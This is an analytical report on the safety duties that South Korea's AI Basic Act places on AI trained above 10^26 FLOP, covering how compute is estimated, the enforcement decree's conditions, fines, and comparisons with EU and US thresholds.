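# Safety duties for AI trained above a compute threshold under South Korea's AI Basic Act

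## Training compute and the layers of the Korean AI law

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act (the Act) places safety duties on companies whose AI took a very large amount of computation to train. A presidential decree sets the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations. Under the decree, the AI must also use state-of-the-art technology and be capable of broad effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. The Act and the decree took effect on 22 January 2026. It is less clear which companies Article 32 binds, because few train AI on that scale and most of them are foreign.

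The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024, and most of it is industrial policy. The English table of contents from the Korea Legislation Research Institute, KLRI (2026), lists seventeen articles on developing the technology and the industry and ten on ethics and trustworthiness, including Article 32, "Obligation to ensure AI safety". Korean lawmakers say 80 to 90 percent of the Act is devoted to promotion, according to Lee (2026), in *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, a paper for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. The law is also called the "AI Framework Act" in English. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology use "Framework Act" in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), but note that "Basic Act" is more literal.

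### The three regulated groups

The Act binds "AI business operators". These include companies that develop and provide AI and companies that offer products or services using AI that someone else developed, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* explains. An operator's duties depend on the kind of AI, and the Act singles out three kinds.

- Generative AI produces text, sound, images or video by imitating the structure and characteristics of its input data, and operators must tell users about it in advance and label what it produces.
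- High-impact AI works in one of the sensitive fields that the Act lists, among them health care, nuclear safety, hiring, lending and student assessment, and could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights there, so its operators owe users risk management, explanations and human oversight.
- AI that meets all three of the decree's conditions, covered AI for short, brings its operator under Article 32, with duties to manage risk, to respond to safety incidents and to submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry).

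Covered AI has no settled name in English. Korean officials and the press often call it "high-performance AI", which is easy to confuse with "high-impact AI". Eichen prefers "frontier AI" in *A Window Into South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, written for an association of privacy professionals. The International Trade Administration, the US government's trade-promotion agency, uses "large-scale advanced AI systems" in *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

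The groups can overlap because each depends on a different fact about the AI: what it produces, where people use it, or how much computation went into training it. Lee points out that a system can be both high-performance and high-impact, and so carry two sets of duties. A language model trained past the threshold and used to screen job applicants could well fall into all three groups. A small program that scores loan applications may be high-impact even if its training compute is far below the 10^26 threshold.

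### What a FLOP is

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is an arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in a format that can hold very large and very small values. Training consists almost entirely of these operations. The computer runs examples through the AI, measures the error in the output, and adjusts the AI's parameters (its internal numbers) to make the next error slightly smaller, repeating this process across all the training data. Cumulative training compute, the measure used in the decree, is the total number of these operations.

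That total does not depend on how long training takes. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations per second, which is about the right order of magnitude for a recent AI chip. Together they perform 10^19 operations per second and reach 10^26 operations in ten million seconds, a little under four months. A company with a tenth as many chips would need just over three years for the same training run and would end up with much the same AI. A threshold on total operations applies equally to both companies, while a threshold on speed would separate them by their data centers rather than by what they built.

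Several English accounts of the Korean rule nonetheless state the threshold as a speed. The Ministry of Science and ICT announced the draft decree on 12 November 2025. The main text of an English translation of its press release, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives the threshold as 10 to the 26th power operations "per second", but the press release's attachment correctly omits "per second". Eichen and Lee repeat the error, and Lee adds a footnote defining FLOPs as the number of calculations a processor performs in one second. The error probably comes from the abbreviation, because many writers use "FLOPs", the plural of FLOP, interchangeably with "FLOPS", the usual measure of a computer's speed.

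The rule's wording almost certainly refers to a total amount of computation, not a speed. Article 23(1) of the draft decree, as quoted in Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, sets the threshold at "cumulative computation used for learning" of at least 10^26 floating-point operations. The law firm Cooley also states the threshold as a cumulative total. If "per second" were taken literally, the rule would apply to nobody, because reaching the threshold would take 100 billion chips running at once, each performing 10^15 operations per second.

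### Estimating the training compute of a language model

Developers seldom publish a figure for training compute, but outsiders can often estimate one. For language models the standard approximation, which researchers at OpenAI popularized in 2020, needs only two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of a word, the unit in which a language model takes in text. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. When a token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The computer then goes backwards through the network to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations.

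The result is approximate. The formula leaves out the computation that relates each token to the others in a passage, which grows with the length of the passage but is usually a small part of the total in large models. The formula is also less accurate for later phases of training than for the main phase. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model generates answers and a grader scores them, but the formula does not include the compute used to generate those answers.

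Many recent models need a further adjustment because they use only part of their network for each token. These mixture-of-experts models divide much of the network into separate blocks, and a small routing component sends each token through a few of them. Parameters in the other blocks do no arithmetic for that token, so the estimate uses the active parameters rather than the total that developers tend to advertise.

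The difference between total and active parameters can determine whether a model exceeds the Korean threshold. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters (10^12) and is trained on 20 trillion tokens (2 × 10^13). If every parameter is active for every token, the estimate is 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is just over the threshold. If the router activates only 100 billion parameters per token, the estimate drops to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about an eighth of the threshold.

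A developer has better information than an outsider and can also calculate training compute from its own records. *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the science ministry's September 2025 drafts and lists three approaches to measuring cumulative compute: theoretical estimation, empirical or statistical methods, and hardware logs. The six-times formula is an example of theoretical estimation. With hardware logs, the developer multiplies the number of chips by the hours they ran and the speed they actually reached, which is often well below the manufacturer's quoted maximum. The two methods should give similar answers for the same run, but a small difference may matter for a model close to the threshold. The result also depends on what is included in the total and when the developer has to calculate it. *Publication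 of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025), by the Korean law firm Bae, Kim & Lee (BKL), lists both questions among those the ministry's safety guideline is meant to clarify.

### Why lawmakers look at training compute

Training compute appeals to lawmakers who want to identify the most capable AI, preferably before the public starts using it. This is partly because researchers have found that a language model's prediction errors fall along a fairly smooth curve as developers spend more compute, with model size and data growing in step, and performance on many practical tasks tends to improve as well. A developer can also calculate compute from its training plan, before the AI exists, whereas a test of dangerous abilities requires a finished model and some agreement on what to test. And because very large training runs are expensive, a high threshold leaves out small companies and most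 university laboratories. Lawmakers use compute as a sign of capability, not as a harm in itself, and how well it indicates capability was disputed during the official review of the Act in 2026.

### Models and systems

The parameters and tokens discussed so far describe a model, which is the trained network, essentially a very large file of numbers with instructions for using them. People use the model as part of a system. A chatbot, for instance, consists of a model plus an interface, standing instructions, filters that block some requests, and perhaps a search tool. One company may train a model and run a chatbot on it while others build the same model into a coding assistant or a hospital's appointment software, in which case one training run underlies at least three systems.

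The Korean Act regulates AI systems and does not define a model. Article 2 defines "AI system" broadly, in CSET's translation, as an AI-based system that infers results such as predictions, recommendations and decisions with varying autonomy and adaptability. This works well enough for high-impact AI, because a model's effect depends on the system it is used in. A model that is harmless in a video game may matter a great deal in a hospital. The definition works less well for a compute threshold. The draft decree, in the wording that Chambers quotes, applies to an "AI system" above the threshold, but the developer uses the compute to train a model, and building another product on top of that model adds little or nothing to the total. On a literal reading, every system that contains a large enough model passes the compute test, even if its maker trained nothing.

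In practice, the science ministry seems to have avoided that result by looking at who did the training. Eichen, summarizing the decree and the guidelines, writes that the Article 32 duties fall on the developer that trained the AI and not on a company that merely uses it, although a company that substantially modifies the AI can itself become responsible. This makes the rule close to one about models, even though the text uses the word "system". Eichen and many others who write about the Act use the two words interchangeably, which matters little for the compute condition but more for determining which company has to file the paperwork.

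### Act, decree, notice and guideline

To know what Article 32 requires, a company has to read the Act, its enforcement decree, the notices and the guidelines. Baker Botts describes these as a hierarchy, with the Act at the top and the guidelines at the bottom.

The Act is a statute, so only the National Assembly can change it. The Act creates the duties in Article 32 but leaves the compute threshold to the enforcement decree, along with other details such as the size at which a foreign company must appoint a representative in Korea. The decree is also binding law, but the government can amend it without a vote in the Assembly. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026) records that the president signed it as Presidential Decree No. 36053 on 21 January 2026, one day before it took effect. The decree sets the threshold at 10^26, so the government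 could raise or lower that figure without any change to the Act.

The minister issues notices (*gosi*), which rank below the decree. A Korean ministry's internal rules normally bind only its own officials, but a notice can also bind companies when a statute or decree delegates a matter to it. The notice under Article 32 is of this kind. It covers how an operator should identify, assess and reduce risks, and how and when to submit the results.

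The guidelines are the lowest layer and are not legally binding. They contain methods, worked examples and forms, and a company may proceed differently as long as it satisfies the higher layers. Companies still have a reason to follow them, because the ministry that writes them also supervises compliance, and a company that follows the ministry's example has less to explain later. Eichen calls the decree and the guidelines together "interpretive rather than legally binding", but the decree is legally binding.

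The ministry published its first drafts of all three lower layers in September 2025. According to BKL, it released the draft decree on 8 September, then two draft notices and five draft guidelines on 17 September. One notice and one guideline concern Article 32. The rest deal with high-impact AI, transparency and impact assessments.

The Act and the decree took effect together in January 2026, but the notice under Article 32 was still a draft in August 2026. According to the International Trade Administration, the guidelines that the ministry has released since January include one on advanced AI safety. For at least the first seven months, operators of covered AI therefore had binding duties and a binding threshold, but only non-binding guidance on how to comply in practice.

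## The duties written into Article 32 in December 2024

Article 32, as the National Assembly passed it in December 2024, has three short paragraphs. They contain no figure for the compute threshold and almost nothing on how to comply. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) includes a full English translation. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University and a member of the presidential council on AI strategy, has argued for years that the Assembly should amend the Act.

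The main duties, in paragraph 1, apply to an AI business operator when an AI system's cumulative training compute reaches a standard set by presidential decree. The operator must identify, assess and mitigate risks "throughout the entire AI lifecycle". It must also establish a risk management system that monitors and responds to "AI-related safety accidents" (other translators write "incidents" for the same Korean word). Under paragraph 2, the operator submits the results to the science minister. Paragraph 3 requires the minister to publish the specific methods for carrying out the duties and details of how to submit the results. This requirement is the legal basis for the notice.

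The duties in paragraph 1 involve different work. A developer assesses and mitigates risk when, for example, it finds in testing that its language model gives usable advice on making a weapon and retrains the model to refuse. If users later find a way around the refusals, the developer needs a monitoring system, with staff who will notice and a procedure for fixing the problem.

Compute is the only test in the statute. The conditions about state-of-the-art technology and broad effects come from the decree, although paragraph 1 only delegates the setting of a standard for the amount of computation. One could argue that the government had no authority to add other kinds of conditions. But these conditions only reduce the number of companies with duties, so operators have little reason to challenge them.

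Article 32 is much shorter than Article 34, which covers high-impact AI, but in some ways it is stricter. Of the two, only Article 34 requires operators to explain results, protect users, assign human oversight and keep documents. But Article 34 lets the minister "recommend" compliance with the detailed measures, while Article 32 has no such softer provision. Article 34 also treats operators as compliant if they have already taken equivalent measures, as defined by decree. Article 32 has no similar rule, so the statute does not require Korea to accept a safety program that a developer built for California or the EU. That recognition would have to come from the notice or the ministry's practice.

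### Why the Assembly included it

The ministry's public explanation was very general. In its press release of 26 December 2024, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) grouped Article 32 with the transparency duties and the duties for high-impact AI, and presented them all as a way to prevent problems arising from AI's technical limits and from misuse. It named high-impact and generative AI as the objects of regulation and did not mention a category based on compute. *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a client note from the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, introduces the Act in the same way and mentions "large-scale AI" only further down, in a table of duties.

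Park traces Article 32 more specifically to the Bletchley Declaration, which governments adopted at a British summit on AI safety in November 2023, and the Seoul Declaration, from the summit that Korea co-hosted in May 2024. Park also sees partial inspiration in SB 1047, a California bill on large AI models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The dates fit, since the Assembly's science committee merged nineteen AI bills into one on 26 November 2024. However, this is a well-placed observer's interpretation, because Park cites the declarations and the bill but no committee minutes or statement from a drafter.

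The compute duty seems to have attracted little debate. Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee... Despite Differences* describes the committee hearing of 17 December 2024, where lawmakers argued about the exemption for defense, the ministry's power to investigate companies, and copyright. Yoo Sang-im, the science minister, answered that later legislation could cover matters that needed their own rules. In the minutes that Park quotes, the committee's chair also preferred to pass the bill and fix it later by amendment. Park blames the loose drafting on the ministry's wish for speed and on a science committee in which three of twenty members had a background in science or technology. Park wanted a different kind of law and is hardly neutral, but the missing definitions in Article 32 are consistent with this criticism.

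The Assembly amended the Act before it took effect but did not change Article 32. According to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), the Assembly passed the amendment on 30 December 2025 and the government promulgated it on 20 January 2026. It reorganized the presidential AI council and dealt with specialist staff, the use of AI in the public sector, and people who have difficulty using AI. Some of it took effect on 22 January, and the government scheduled the rest for 21 July. The contents lists for the original Act (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2025) and the amended Act (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026) show that the amendment added articles on research institutes and on help with the cost of AI services but kept Article 32's heading. The duties in Park's translation match those that Shin & Kim summarized in December 2024.

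### What the wording leaves open

The Act does not define "lifecycle". Engineers generally use the word for everything from design and data collection through training, testing and release to retirement. In its comments on the draft notice, BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, also takes the word to include development and training. But an AI system falls under Article 32 only when its cumulative compute reaches the threshold. By then the developer has chosen the design and the data, and much of the training is over. A developer planning a very large training run can foresee reaching the threshold and could assess risks from the start, but the text does not clearly require this.

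It is also unclear when the lifecycle ends. If a company publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download and later withdraws its own chatbot, other people can keep running their copies. The Act does not settle whether the company must keep monitoring for incidents, or how it could.

The duties may not apply to AI that a company trains but never offers to anyone. Park paraphrases the Act's definition of a developer as someone who "develops and provides" AI, and a company that trains a model above the threshold but uses it only internally arguably provides nothing, at least until release. The other type of operator is a business that uses AI to offer a product or service, and Eichen reports that the ministry's guidance excludes internal experiments and testing from this category too. Article 4 also exempts AI developed or used for defense or national security, with the details again left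 to the decree. At the December hearing, the lawmaker Kim Yong-min objected that this exemption could exclude almost anything.

The statute also leaves unclear which company in a supply chain has these duties, because Article 32 applies to all "AI business operators" without distinguishing developers from businesses that use AI. The EU's AI Act distinguishes providers, which develop AI, from distributors and deployers, and it places its duties for the largest models on providers, according to Park's comparison of the two laws. Only the ministry's later guidance assigns the Korean duties to the developer, with an exception for companies that substantially modify the AI.

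BSA's objection to that exception is largely an objection to Article 32 itself. Suppose one company trains a model to just below the threshold, and a second company adds enough training to push the total over it. The second company must then manage risks across the whole lifecycle, including training it had no part in and test results it may never have seen. The original developer has no duties under Article 32 because its model stayed below the threshold. BSA wants the second company to be responsible only for the risks its changes create. BSA's members would benefit from this, but the problem is real because the statute contains a single, undivided set of duties. Such cases should be fairly rare for now, since ordinary fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) adds very little compute to a model's total.

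Whether the duties apply to a model or a system was still unsettled in August 2026, when BSA asked the ministry to choose the model. If they applied to systems, the ministry might receive hundreds of reports about one training run. According to Park, BSA had asked in October 2025 that the duties for high-impact AI apply to systems. The two requests are consistent because only high-impact status depends on how people use the AI.

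The Act does not define "safety accident" either, so a developer cannot tell from the statute alone whether a near miss counts or how serious an injury has to be. The ministry later proposed a definition in the draft notice.

The statute does not specify whether operators must send the minister the full risk assessment or a shorter account of what they did. Article 32 sets no deadline for submission and no schedule for updates, and the minister has no duty to evaluate the submission, reply to it or publish it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) lists the submission duty under transparency, with the caveat that it is not strictly a transparency obligation toward the end user. Article 32 gives the public no access to the submissions. Lee explains that operators of high-impact AI, by contrast, must post their risk mitigation plans and user protection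 measures online. A job applicant could therefore learn more from the Act's disclosures about a hiring tool than about the far larger language model behind it.

### No license, audit or power to stop training

Article 32 does not require a license to train AI above the threshold, approval to release it, or an outside audit. It also gives the minister no power to halt a training run and sets no level of risk at which a developer must withhold a model. Developers must mitigate the risks they find, but the statute does not specify how much mitigation is enough, so a company could in principle report a serious remaining risk and still release the model. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the Korean Act does not prohibit any AI practices outright.

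If Park is right about SB 1047, the Korean drafters left out its strongest controls. The California bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely and, from 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year, but Article 32 requires neither.

Other articles of the Act provide for outside checks, but these are voluntary. Under Article 30, the government supports private verification and certification of AI safety. Shin & Kim note that state bodies give priority to certified high-impact AI when buying, an incentive that does not depend on training compute. Article 12 provides for an AI Safety Institute, and Park reports that the ministry asked the institute to prepare the guideline on Article 32. Article 32 gives the institute no right to examine a developer's model.

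ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, says the Korean Act leans toward oversight after products reach the market, while the EU relies on obligations beforehand. This is only partly true of Article 32. A developer may have to start its own risk work well before release, but the government has no formal role until it receives the results or suspects a breach.

### From a breach to a fine

A company can breach Article 32 by failing to assess risks, by having no system for incidents, or by submitting nothing to the minister. None of these leads directly to a fine. The route goes through an investigation and then an order:

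1. Under Article 40(1), the minister may investigate after discovering or suspecting a breach, or after receiving a report or complaint. Shin & Kim list both the safety measures and the submission of results among the duties covered.
2. If the investigation confirms a breach, the minister may order the company under Article 40(3) to stop or correct it.
3. If the company disobeys the order, the minister may impose an administrative fine of up to 30 million won under Article 43.

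Shin & Kim identify only three grounds for a fine in the Act: disobeying an order, failing to tell users in advance that a product runs on high-impact or generative AI, and, for foreign companies that are large enough, failing to appoint a domestic representative. A company can therefore be fined directly for failing to notify users, but it can be fined over a missing risk assessment for one of the world's largest AI models only if it also disobeys an order.

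The minister's order could matter more than the fine. Most breaches of Article 32 would be failures to act, so the minister would most obviously order the company to carry out the assessment or submit the results. Park and the law firm DLA Piper's guide *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* both describe a power to issue suspension orders as well as corrective ones. It is unclear whether the ministry could use that power to make a company withdraw a model until it complied. Article 32 does not provide for this, and a company would probably argue that the minister may suspend only the breach, not the whole service.

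The maximum fine of 30 million won, which Park converts to about 20,000 US dollars, is tiny compared with the cost of training. A developer running 10,000 chips at two dollars per chip per hour spends that much every hour, and needs nearly four months to reach the threshold. The fine is unlikely to deter anyone on its own, but developers have better reasons to comply, such as their reputation and their relations with the Korean government.

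Korean companies nonetheless worried about the investigation power. At the December 2024 hearing, the lawmaker Park Jun-tae complained that the science committee had added it while merging the bills. By April 2025 the government was considering exceptions in the decree, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*, which reports a fear that a single investigation could cripple a start-up. That fear applies more to the labeling rules than to Article 32, because a start-up is unlikely to pay for training above the compute threshold.

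The ministry is mostly not using these powers for now. When the Act took effect on 22 January 2026, the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year. Eichen describes it as a delay in fines and warns that the ministry can still issue corrective orders. Park describes a broader pause, under which the ministry will investigate only serious matters such as loss of life or human rights abuses. Since an order normally follows an investigation, a developer that submits nothing but causes no serious harm probably faces little risk of enforcement before late January 2027. The duties still apply during the grace period, so a developer of covered AI that has no risk management system is already in breach, even if it is not yet fined.

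## How the decree set the threshold at 10^26 in 2025

The science ministry planned to publish a draft of the enforcement decree by the end of June 2025, according to Lee, but did not release the first version until 8 September. Chambers and Partners (2025) report that it had held more than 70 rounds of consultation by then. The threshold was 10^26 FLOP in that draft and in every later version. The ministry did change the legal status of the other two conditions by moving them from a draft notice into the decree.

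### From the September draft to the final decree

Article 23(1) of the September draft applied to an AI system that reached 10^26 FLOP and also met criteria that the science minister would publish, considering "the level of development of AI technology and the degree of risk".

The ministry proposed those criteria nine days later in its draft safety notice. BSA's *「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」시행령 (안)* (2025), the software association's comments on the draft decree, quotes them from Article 3(2) of the notice. The system had to use the most advanced AI technology currently found in AI systems and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on human life, physical safety and fundamental rights.

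The Ministry of Science and ICT published the next version on 12 November and took comments until 22 December. The provision kept its number and structure. In the attachment to its press release, the ministry explained that even for systems above the threshold, further conditions could reflect the state of the technology and the level of risk. BSA's letter of 22 December still placed those conditions in the notice. On 24 December, Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the ministry would finalize the decree largely as drafted.

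This provision changed anyway. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) cites it as Article 24 of the final decree and includes all three conditions in the definition. The new article number matters little, since the articles on transparency, high-impact AI and domestic representatives also moved up by one, presumably because the ministry had inserted an article earlier in the text. Chambers and Partners' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry* describes the final decree as more detailed than the November draft, but gives the rule on domestic representatives as its example. The change to the safety provision seems to have attracted little attention.

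Putting the conditions in the decree had a large practical effect. Under the drafts, Article 32 covered only systems that met criteria the minister had published in a notice, and that notice was still a draft in August 2026. If the September wording had survived, Article 32 would arguably have applied to no AI for at least the first seven months. Instead, it could apply from 22 January. The minister also lost some discretion, since changing the conditions now requires an amendment to the presidential decree, which has to go through the cabinet.

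### The three conditions

Under the final decree, a system is covered AI only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Its cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 FLOP.
2. It uses the most advanced AI technology.
3. It is likely to have broad and serious effects on life, physical safety and fundamental rights.

English summaries tend to shorten the condition about effects. Those by Shin & Kim and the International Trade Administration mention only fundamental rights, while ZDNet Korea's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로* (2026) also includes life and physical safety, as the draft notice did. The difference is probably small, since most lawyers would count life and physical safety as fundamental rights.

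The effects condition resembles the Act's test for high-impact AI, but it is not limited to the listed sensitive fields, and the effects must be broad as well as serious. For example, a diagnostic tool that only one hospital uses might be high-impact because it could endanger patients, but affect too few people for its effects to count as broad.

Two invented cases show how a system above the compute threshold could escape Article 32 through the technology or effects condition.

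Suppose a company trains a language model with 500 billion parameters, all of them active, on 40 trillion tokens. The six-times formula puts the training compute at 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. At launch, the model is among the best in the world, and Article 32 applies. Three years later, the company still sells it as a cheap option, but rivals have moved on to better methods. The compute total cannot fall, but the company could argue that the model no longer uses the most advanced technology and that its duties have ended, even if people can misuse the model just as easily as before.

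Suppose another company uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP and the newest methods available to train a model that generates scenery for films and video games. This model meets the compute and technology conditions. But generated scenery seems unlikely to have broad and serious effects on anyone's life or rights, so the model probably falls outside Article 32. The company still has to label the model's output because it is generative AI.

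A frontier general-purpose chatbot could not easily avoid the safety duties by failing one of the extra conditions, because millions of people ask it about medicine, law and chemistry, and its developer usually advertises it as state of the art. The conditions therefore matter mostly for ageing and specialized models. Since they can only narrow the scope of Article 32, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP falls outside it, however dangerous the model is.

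### Who decides, and by what test

An operator can formally ask the ministry to confirm whether its AI counts as high-impact. Under the November draft, the ministry had 30 days to answer and could extend that once by another 30. An operator that disagreed with the answer would have ten days to ask for a second review, according to comments on the September draft by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025), an American trade group whose members include Google and Amazon. The ministry would then consult a committee of experts.

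Shin & Kim describe no such procedure for Article 32, and they do not say in their summary of the decree who decides whether a system meets the technology and effects conditions. The developer therefore seems to make the first judgment. Its duties begin when its system meets the conditions, without any decision by the ministry, and it has nothing to submit if it concludes that the system does not meet them. The ministry could disagree, but it would normally have to investigate first, and it is mostly not investigating during the grace period. If they still disagreed, a court would have to interpret the decree.

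The technology condition gives a court little guidance. The word "currently" in the draft notice suggests that the standard changes as the field advances, but it is unclear whether models are compared with the best AI in the world or the best in Korea. It is also unclear whether the condition concerns a model's methods or its performance. Most large language models use variants of the same basic design, so if up-to-date methods are enough, nearly every new model passes. If the model has to perform among the best, someone has to choose the tests and the cut-off score.

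The effects condition has a different problem, because applying it requires some of the work that Article 32 demands. A developer cannot be sure whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon without testing it. But Article 32 requires developers to identify and assess risks only for covered AI, so a developer that does no testing can sincerely report that it knows of no serious risk.

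Shin & Kim's account of the decree does not settle whether a model's risk should be judged with or without its safeguards. For example, a model might give usable instructions for a nerve agent after its main training but refuse to do so after further safety training. The risk is plainly serious before the safety training and may be small afterwards. It would make more sense to judge the model without its safeguards, since otherwise a developer could fall outside Article 32 by mitigating risk well, and would then have no duty under it to keep the safeguards working.

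Lee wrote in July 2026 that the standard for "high-performance" AI was not yet clear. She also reported that South Korea's human rights commission expected the decree's lack of clarity to create gaps and loopholes. The commission was criticizing the decree in general, but its criticism fits these two conditions well.

### Where the figure came from

In its November press release, the ministry based the 10^26 threshold on advances in AI technology and regulatory trends abroad, "such as the U.S. 10 to the 26th power standard". The attachment adds that the EU uses 10^25 and California 10^26. The press release does not list the models that the threshold would cover, or explain why the ministry preferred the American figure to the European one. The most likely explanation is that a higher threshold imposes duties on fewer companies, which fits the ministry's description of the whole decree as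 promoting AI more than regulating it, with only the minimum necessary requirements.

The 10^26 figure goes back to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order told companies to report to the federal government on their largest models, including how they protected the trained parameters from theft and what their safety tests had found. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. These thresholds were to apply until the Commerce Department set its own. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the best-known model of the time, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the order was aimed at the next generation of models. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, which left no federal American standard by the time of the first Korean draft, more than seven months later.

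California lawmakers used the same number in SB 1047, which was vetoed, and again in its successor, SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The Korean ministry had published its figure three weeks earlier, so it cannot have copied the threshold from an enacted California law, though it could cite SB 53 as support in November. The threshold more likely came from the executive order, perhaps by way of the California bills.

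The ministry took the 10^26 figure from California's SB 53 but not the rules that accompany it. SB 53 has no condition about advanced technology or serious effects, so compute alone makes a model a "frontier model". Its definition of a developer includes a company that has started training and intends to pass 10^26, so duties can begin before the total reaches the threshold. Korea's Act leaves open whether they can. California instead narrows its law by company size. Every frontier model developer must report critical safety incidents, but only those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars must publish a full safety framework.

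New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same compute figure and revenue test. A small company that trained a model past 10^26 would therefore have lighter duties than a large one in both states. In Korea, the small company would have the same Article 32 duties as a large one if its model met the other two conditions.

The American rules count both integer and floating-point operations, while the Korean decree counts only floating-point operations. This hardly matters today because developers train large models almost entirely in floating-point formats. But if a developer moved much of its training to integer arithmetic, the Korean rule, read literally, would exclude that part from the total.

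### Why the EU threshold is different

South Korea's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is ten times the EU's 10^25. A cluster of 10,000 chips that needs nearly four months to reach the Korean threshold would pass the EU's in less than twelve days. Training a language model with 100 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is three times the EU threshold and less than a third of Korea's.

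The EU and Korea both regulate AI by its use and by technical thresholds. The EU's AI Act has a list of high-risk uses, much like Korea's high-impact AI, and a separate set of duties for the most capable general-purpose models, where the compute threshold applies. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* draws a different but equally misleading contrast, in which the EU regulates AI by its use and Korea applies technical thresholds.

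| Rule | Training compute | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, enforcement decree, Article 24 | At least 10^26 FLOP | Most advanced technology, and likely broad and serious effects |
| EU, AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP | Provider can contest the presumption; Commission can add models below the figure |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Fullest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
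| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | More than 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| US, Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | None |

The EU's figure also has a different legal function. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model belongs to the strictest category, models "with systemic risk", if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have such capabilities. Its provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the provider can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, which the Commission accepts or rejects. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the category, on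 its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, based on factors such as test results and the number of users.

The two laws therefore use similar criteria. Advanced capabilities in the EU correspond roughly to Korea's technology condition, and systemic risk, which includes serious harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights, corresponds to the effects condition. The EU treats compute as provisional evidence that the other two criteria are met, while Korea requires all three.

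This matters most when the facts are uncertain, such as when a developer's new model has passed both compute thresholds but nobody has measured its risks well. In the EU, the developer has to notify the Commission and comply with the duties unless it can persuade the Commission otherwise. In Korea, it can decide for itself that the effects condition is not met, and Article 32 does not require it to report that decision to the ministry. The EU's method puts a burden on companies, since a harmless model can fall into the category and its provider then has to argue for an exemption, but it does let the regulator know that the model exists.

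CCIA complained that the Korean rule would miss DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with strong performance and unusually low training compute. Its developer's published figures, 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, give about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both the Korean and EU thresholds. The European Commission could still designate such a model, but the Korean ministry could bring it under Article 32 only if the decree were changed.

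### What the consultation changed

CCIA and BSA wanted the ministry to drop the compute threshold and regulate by risk or capability instead, an argument raised again in the 2026 review of the Act. They also proposed changes to the wording in case the threshold stayed.

Both asked for Article 23 to apply to AI models, not AI systems. CCIA argued that the draft would force companies to repeat the same risk assessment for each system built on one model. Its suggested text covered only base models and expressly excluded fine-tuned versions. CCIA also asked the ministry to put the three criteria in legally binding text and to require the minister to review the threshold periodically with industry experts.

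BSA's main addition was a way to contest coverage. A developer would submit test results and technical documents to show that its model posed no risk of broad and serious harm, and the ministry would review them. BSA presented this as a step toward the EU's system. Its objection that the rule treated any model with high training compute as high-impact was weak, because the rule had two extra conditions, quoted in BSA's own letter, and compute alone was never enough. The request for a procedure is more convincing. A company that is fairly sure its model does not meet the effects condition still has no formal way to have the ministry confirm this, and it may comply just to be safe.

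The ministry made one of these changes by putting the three criteria in the final decree, as CCIA had asked for them to be in binding text. The decree went further than CCIA's own draft wording, which would have let the notice state the criteria. It is unclear whether the ministry acted because of CCIA's letter, since Yoo reports that safety duties were among the main subjects of the comments the ministry received.

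The other requests seem to have failed. The ministry kept the compute threshold and left it at 10^26, and it rejected calls to suspend the Act's regulatory duties altogether. ZDNet Korea's account of the conditions still refers to a "system", and BSA asked again in August 2026 for the word to be changed to "model". Shin & Kim's summary of the decree mentions no exclusion for fine-tuned models, no periodic review of the threshold and no procedure for contesting coverage.

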